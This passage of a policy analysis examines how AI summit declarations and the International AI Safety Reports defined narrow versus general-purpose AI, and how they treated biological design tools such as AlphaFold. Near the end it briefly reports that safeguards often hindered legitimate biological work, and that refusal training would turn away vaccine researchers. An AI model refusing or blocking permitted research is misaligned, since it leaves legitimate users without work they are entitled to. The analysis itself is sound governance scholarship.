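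The signatories support open models. They describe one of the summit's principles as finding solutions while "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", and they announce a platform to support openness and public-interest AI. The reference to national frameworks leaves governments free to restrict dangerous models, but the statement makes no other exception for models that might be risky to release. The only safety provision that covers AlphaFold and the toxicity predictor is the general wish that AI be safe and trustworthy.

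The ministers had hoped to have threshold proposals ready before Paris, but none seem to have appeared. Transformer's *Leaked* found thresholds "entirely absent" from a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January, which also had no roadmap for developing them. The draft's paragraph on safety is identical in the version that the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated on 7 February and in the one that countries signed. Transformer linked the omission to Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France and had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

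### The UK and US refusals

Nearly 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not. A UK government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons in almost the same words when answering a question from the House of Lords. The UK did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

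Neither the spokesperson nor Twycross mentioned biology, weapons thresholds or narrow AI, although help with biological weapons would be an obvious example of a harder question around national security and the UK had pushed the subject at both earlier summits. The missing thresholds may have bothered British officials, but there is no public evidence that biological tools did.

The Law Gazette reported that the United States gave no official reasons for refusing. In its view, the two countries had refused for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and he wanted "pro-growth AI policies" to come before safety. A government with that view was unlikely to have refused because it wanted stricter rules on protein-design software.

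### Biosecurity on the sidelines

People at Paris discussed biological tools outside the main negotiations. The NTI and RAND workshop, an official side event, brought together about 25 experts, including staff of AI safety institutes and model developers. According to NTI, one of its goals was a shared framework for understanding the thresholds at which AI development presents "unacceptable biological risks". Governments had hoped to have their own proposals by then, but the experts were still discussing how to agree on definitions and win political support for them.

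The participants took a broader view of which models to examine than the ministers had at Seoul. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues report that they wanted "both general and specialised AI tools" tested against misuse scenarios. They also favoured "if-then" thresholds, under which a measurable sign of danger triggers a safeguard even if nobody can calculate the full risk. This approach could cover either test case, because the trigger depends on what a model is found to be capable of. But this was advice from a workshop, and no government adopted it in the summit statement. Two days before the summit opened, the *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025) also included a talk on governing biological AI models.

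### New Delhi and Geneva

Before the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, Greg Butchello of NTI wrote that the intersection of AI and biology "still isn't getting the attention it needs". He asked governments and science funders to give developers incentives to build safeguards into their tools. He pointed to the International Bio Funders Compact, whose members require safeguards in the projects they fund and help pay for those safeguards. Funders have leverage over academic laboratories that AI companies and summit hosts lack, so working through funders is a more promising way to reach the makers of biological tools than another company pledge.

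The governments in New Delhi did not take it up. The AI Impact Summit declaration (2026) had 89 endorsers, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, and contains nothing on biology, weapons, thresholds or narrow AI. Its security passage recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions in general terms. In the science passage, which is the most relevant to protein design, the endorsers want to remove barriers to AI research and make its infrastructure more widely available. Companies also made new voluntary commitments at the summit, but these concerned testing across languages and data on how people use AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

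Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), by the Swiss communications office, BAKOM, lists the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the priorities as seizing AI's opportunities and fostering its safe and responsible use. BAKOM does not mention biological tools, though they could fit under the second priority. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), by GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation, draws on a roundtable with 42 participants and 52 substantive written submissions. Its five priority areas do not include biological tools either. The most closely related proposal is a workstream on high-risk uses of AI, focused on military AI and surveillance.

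## How the international scientific reports drew the line

The mandate for the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley mentioned only frontier AI. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the summit's chair announced a review of research on frontier AI models. The review would have a "narrowly defined scope", and Yoshua Bengio and a group of academics would summarise existing work without recommending policies. The chair linked the report to the Bletchley Declaration, which had counted some narrow AI as part of the frontier, but did not repeat that definition or give another.

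The scientists had full discretion over the report's content and built it around "general-purpose AI" instead of "frontier AI". Bengio credited an advisory panel of government nominees with initially shaping the scope.

### The interim report's wide definition and narrow focus

In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio's group said it did not address risks from narrow AI. It cited the short time available for writing and its view that general-purpose AI was advancing fastest and had less-studied risks. The time constraint is believable, since the group had only about six months. The claim about less-studied risks is doubtful for biological design tools, because hardly anyone had measured their risks. The group was probably thinking of other systems, since its examples of harm from narrow AI include biased hiring, car crashes and bad medical recommendations.

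But the group's definition of general-purpose AI brought some biological tools back in, because it included AI that can do a wide variety of tasks "within specific domains, like structural biology". The group listed AlphaFold 3 as an example, alongside GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney. Seven months earlier, the UK government, which also ran the secretariat for Bengio's group, had excluded AlphaFold as too narrow. AlphaFold 3 handles more kinds of molecule than the earlier version, but most of the disagreement comes from the definitions. The UK government in effect wanted a model's tasks to range across fields, while Bengio's group allowed them all to lie within one.

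The wider definition is reasonable, since to a biologist, predicting a protein's shape and designing a new protein are quite different jobs. But it is hard to apply without a way of counting tasks. The group described narrow AI as doing one task or "a few very similar tasks", and somebody outside biology could easily describe everything AlphaFold does that way. The group itself seems to have had trouble with the distinction. Its chapter on capabilities cites a study as evidence about general-purpose protein models, and its chapter on risks cites the same study as evidence about narrow tools.

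The group also limited its focus to general-purpose AI at least as capable as the most advanced systems of the day, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. This limit could exclude models that the wider definition included. If "capable" means ability across many kinds of task, no biological model qualifies, including AlphaFold 3, and the clause about structural biology has no effect. If it means ability within the model's own field, AlphaFold 3 qualifies, but an older or weaker protein model does not, even if someone could misuse it. The words "match or exceed" had caused the same difficulty in the Bletchley Declaration.

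A capability floor makes sense for chatbots, because the most advanced models tend to pose the greatest risks, but it is less clearly suited to biological tools. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), raises a similar doubt about thresholds based on computing power.

### Evidence from outside the scope

In its section on "dual use science", Bengio's group followed Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and greater maximum harm. It mostly discussed language models when it covered access, while nearly all its evidence for greater maximum harm came from tools that it called narrow. These tools could already redesign proteins, predict which viral mutations might evade immunity and propose plausible new toxic molecules.

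So for one of the two risks, the group relied on systems that it had officially left out. This was sensible, and it had said it would use evidence about narrow AI where relevant. But its main conclusion did not cover those systems. It found no clear evidence that current general-purpose AI helped malicious people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. That comparison works well for a chatbot, which people can use instead of a search engine, but is much less useful for a protein design tool, because a web search cannot return a protein that nobody has thought of before. The group also did not assess the risk of chemical weapons, for lack of scientific work.

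### AlphaFold's promotion in 2025

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts and published in January 2025, kept the clause on structural biology but tightened it slightly by requiring the tasks within a field to be "sufficiently distinct". It still excluded narrow AI, but dropped lack of time as a reason and kept only the other, that general-purpose AI was advancing fastest and its risks were less understood. It also listed AlphaFold 3 with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as an example of the most advanced general-purpose AI. This only makes sense if excelling in a single field is enough to meet the capability floor.

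The experts then reclassified AlphaFold2, the older version. Its developers had designed it for the narrow task of predicting protein structures, but other researchers had since fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of data) for a variety of other tasks, so the experts concluded that it met their definition.

By this reasoning, a model can become general-purpose years after its release, without being changed, because other people find new uses for it. That does little harm in a scientific review, but it would be a serious problem in a regulation, since developers could not know at release whether the regulation covered their model.

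The experts acknowledged "substantial debate" about when a model trained on scientific data becomes general-purpose. In a chart of recent progress, they separated language models, general-purpose biological models and specialised biological models. They classed EVEscape, a tool that predicts which mutations might help a virus escape immunity, as specialised. But it could arguably also count as general-purpose, because they wrote that it uses a foundation model trained on DNA, and their definition includes any system based on a general-purpose model.

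### What the evidence measured

The 2025 evidence on language models came largely from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, which other models have long since overtaken. Evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological threats above plans by PhD-level experts 72% of the time. OpenAI therefore raised its assessment of the model's biological risk from low to medium, but did not test how much o1 helped novices.

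The main figures for biological models measure how useful they are for science. AlphaFold 3 raised accuracy at predicting how proteins bind to small molecules from 42% to 90%. EVEscape predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. Working out how much a higher score would help somebody make a weapon takes a further step. In its tests, OpenAI asked about weapons directly. The experts explained that there are few direct tests of design tools because somebody has to make and test the designs, which is expensive, and because treaty obligations restrict such work in many countries.

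*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review from the month the experts stopped collecting evidence, also treated language models and biological tools as separate problems. It found the research on both immature and often speculative, and concluded that neither posed an immediate risk. Its conclusion about language models soon became outdated. During 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The evidence on biological tools has changed less.

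The experts explained that a chatbot's safeguards do not transfer easily to a biological model because the range of dangerous outputs is too wide to define in a filter and overlaps heavily with outputs useful in medicine. Some developers had left pathogen data out of their training sets, but in some cases other researchers later fine-tuned the models on the missing viral data for beneficial purposes.

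### The 2026 report

For the second full report, in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the focus to "emerging risks", meaning risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They cited the Bletchley Declaration on the "particular safety risks" that arise at the frontier, but ended the quotation before the part of the same sentence that includes "relevant specific narrow AI". They left broader concerns, such as fairness and privacy, to other assessments, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but did not do the same with biological design tools.

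The definition also became less consistent. The opening chapter contrasts general-purpose AI with AI specialised for one "function or domain". Read literally, this excludes AlphaFold 3 and reverses the earlier clause on structural biology. But a table in the same chapter lists AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, along with three other biological models, including Evo 2, which learns from genomes. The rule that brings biological models into the report now appears only in a note under the table, which explains that people can adapt such models for a variety of tasks.

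The definition matters less in the section on biological and chemical risks, because Bengio and colleagues also discuss narrower tools that fall outside it. They connect biological tools to general-purpose AI by noting that some biological foundation models are adaptable enough to meet the definition and that general-purpose agents can now operate more specialised tools. One of the writers was Richard Moulange, who in 2023 had called for a precise definition of dangerous design tools.

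The first of these links covers the report's most striking example, the virus whose whole genome researchers designed with a biological foundation model. Under this definition, the model is general-purpose AI, even though it is of no use outside biology. It would very probably not count as frontier AI under the definition that companies accepted at Seoul.

The second link is harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues found that most evaluations test one tool at a time, whereas a real project might involve several AI systems. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum also warned that combining an agent with a biological tool may create risks that evaluators miss when they test either one alone. People are already using such combinations. NTI found that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had made biological software more accessible, although its interviews suggested that safeguards often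 hindered legitimate work.

Bengio and colleagues give three detailed examples of companies that added safeguards in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added them to a general-purpose language model or an agent built on one. They write that safeguards for specialised biological tools tend to lag behind. Developers of such tools have tried removing pathogen data, restricting access, marking outputs so that others can trace them, and training models to refuse queries about dangerous viruses. Researchers have not thoroughly tested many of these measures, and users can strip them from open-weight models.

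*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a stronger claim about refusals. It argues that biological foundation models cannot detect what a user intends and so cannot refuse a request, which means that safety depends mostly on outside controls such as access limits and monitoring. This is a little overstated, given the refusal training that Bengio and colleagues mention. But a model that refuses anything involving a certain virus will also refuse vaccine researchers, and it has no good way to distinguish them from users who intend harm.

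### Where the figures on biological tools come from

Bengio and colleagues write that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high misuse potential, that 61.5% of these were fully open source, and that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

The first two figures match a risk index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index covered 57 state-of-the-art tools. It rated 13 of them "Red", or high concern, which gives the 23%, and another 15 "Amber", for case-by-case follow-up. The 61.5% therefore refers to eight of the 13 Red tools, and counting one tool more or fewer would change it by almost eight percentage points.

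The index also covered only leading tools, so the 23% figure does not apply to all biological tools. Accessibility counted towards a tool's rating, so it is unsurprising that most Red tools are open. The *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a later project that builds on the index, notes that the index does not name the tools it assessed. Withholding the names is prudent, but it prevents outsiders from checking the ratings. Zakaria (2026) explained in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation, that the index is meant to pick out tools for deeper assessment. A Red rating therefore falls well short of evidence that a tool would help somebody make a weapon.

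The third figure probably comes from an Epoch AI database. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in 2025 that fewer than 3% of over 360 models, or around ten, had any safeguards. They had prioritized recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact, and they found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The share among all biological models was therefore probably lower.

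Epoch AI's larger 2026 survey found documented safeguards for 3.2% of 1,196 models, about the same share as the earlier survey. More than half of the models with safeguards are frontier language models. The survey found safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of all other models, or about 17 models. Formal risk assessments before release are also rare, at 2.5% of the whole sample, and most are for frontier language models. The 1.4% figure does not show that developers have become more careless since 2025, because the new survey includes many more minor models.

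Epoch AI collected about 34,000 candidate papers from academic databases and used language models to select the relevant ones and extract the details. Its staff checked every model recorded as having safeguards, so there should be few false positives. But they reviewed only 72 models in full, so the language models may have missed safeguards in the rest. The extraction also relied on what papers describe, so it might miss vetting that a laboratory does without reporting it. These gaps could plausibly double the 1.4%, but they could not bring it close to 95%.

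The survey did not assess whether the safeguards work. A model trained without pathogen data counts as having a safeguard even if its weights are public and a user could restore the missing ability. RAND describes existing assessments of biological tools as mostly static, and is building an observatory to assess new tools as they appear. It also plans a calculator to help developers estimate the risks of their own tools.

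### AlphaFold and the toxicity predictor

Bengio's group has counted AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose in all three reports, although the main definition in the latest one suggests it is not. Epoch AI uses nearly the opposite rule. In its 2026 survey, a model that works mainly in one domain, such as proteins, goes in that domain's category, and structure predictors like AlphaFold count as protein engineering tools. Combining the two sources' figures for "general-purpose" models would therefore mix different sets of models.

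A model that only predicts how toxic a molecule is would normally count as narrow in all three reports. The interim report also left out chemical risks, so such a model fell outside its scope for two reasons. But a predictor made by fine-tuning a general-purpose chemistry model would count as general-purpose, even if it gave the same answers as a narrow one trained from scratch. This could affect many models, since developers of biological tools often adapt earlier ones.

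The 2025 and 2026 reports did warn readers about this kind of tool, citing drug-discovery software that researchers had redirected to increase toxicity. The surveys are less helpful. Epoch AI left out simple models that screen molecules but cannot generate new ones, and it counted predictions of properties such as toxicity only when people use them for design. Its figures on safeguards therefore do not cover toxicity predictors that are not used for design.
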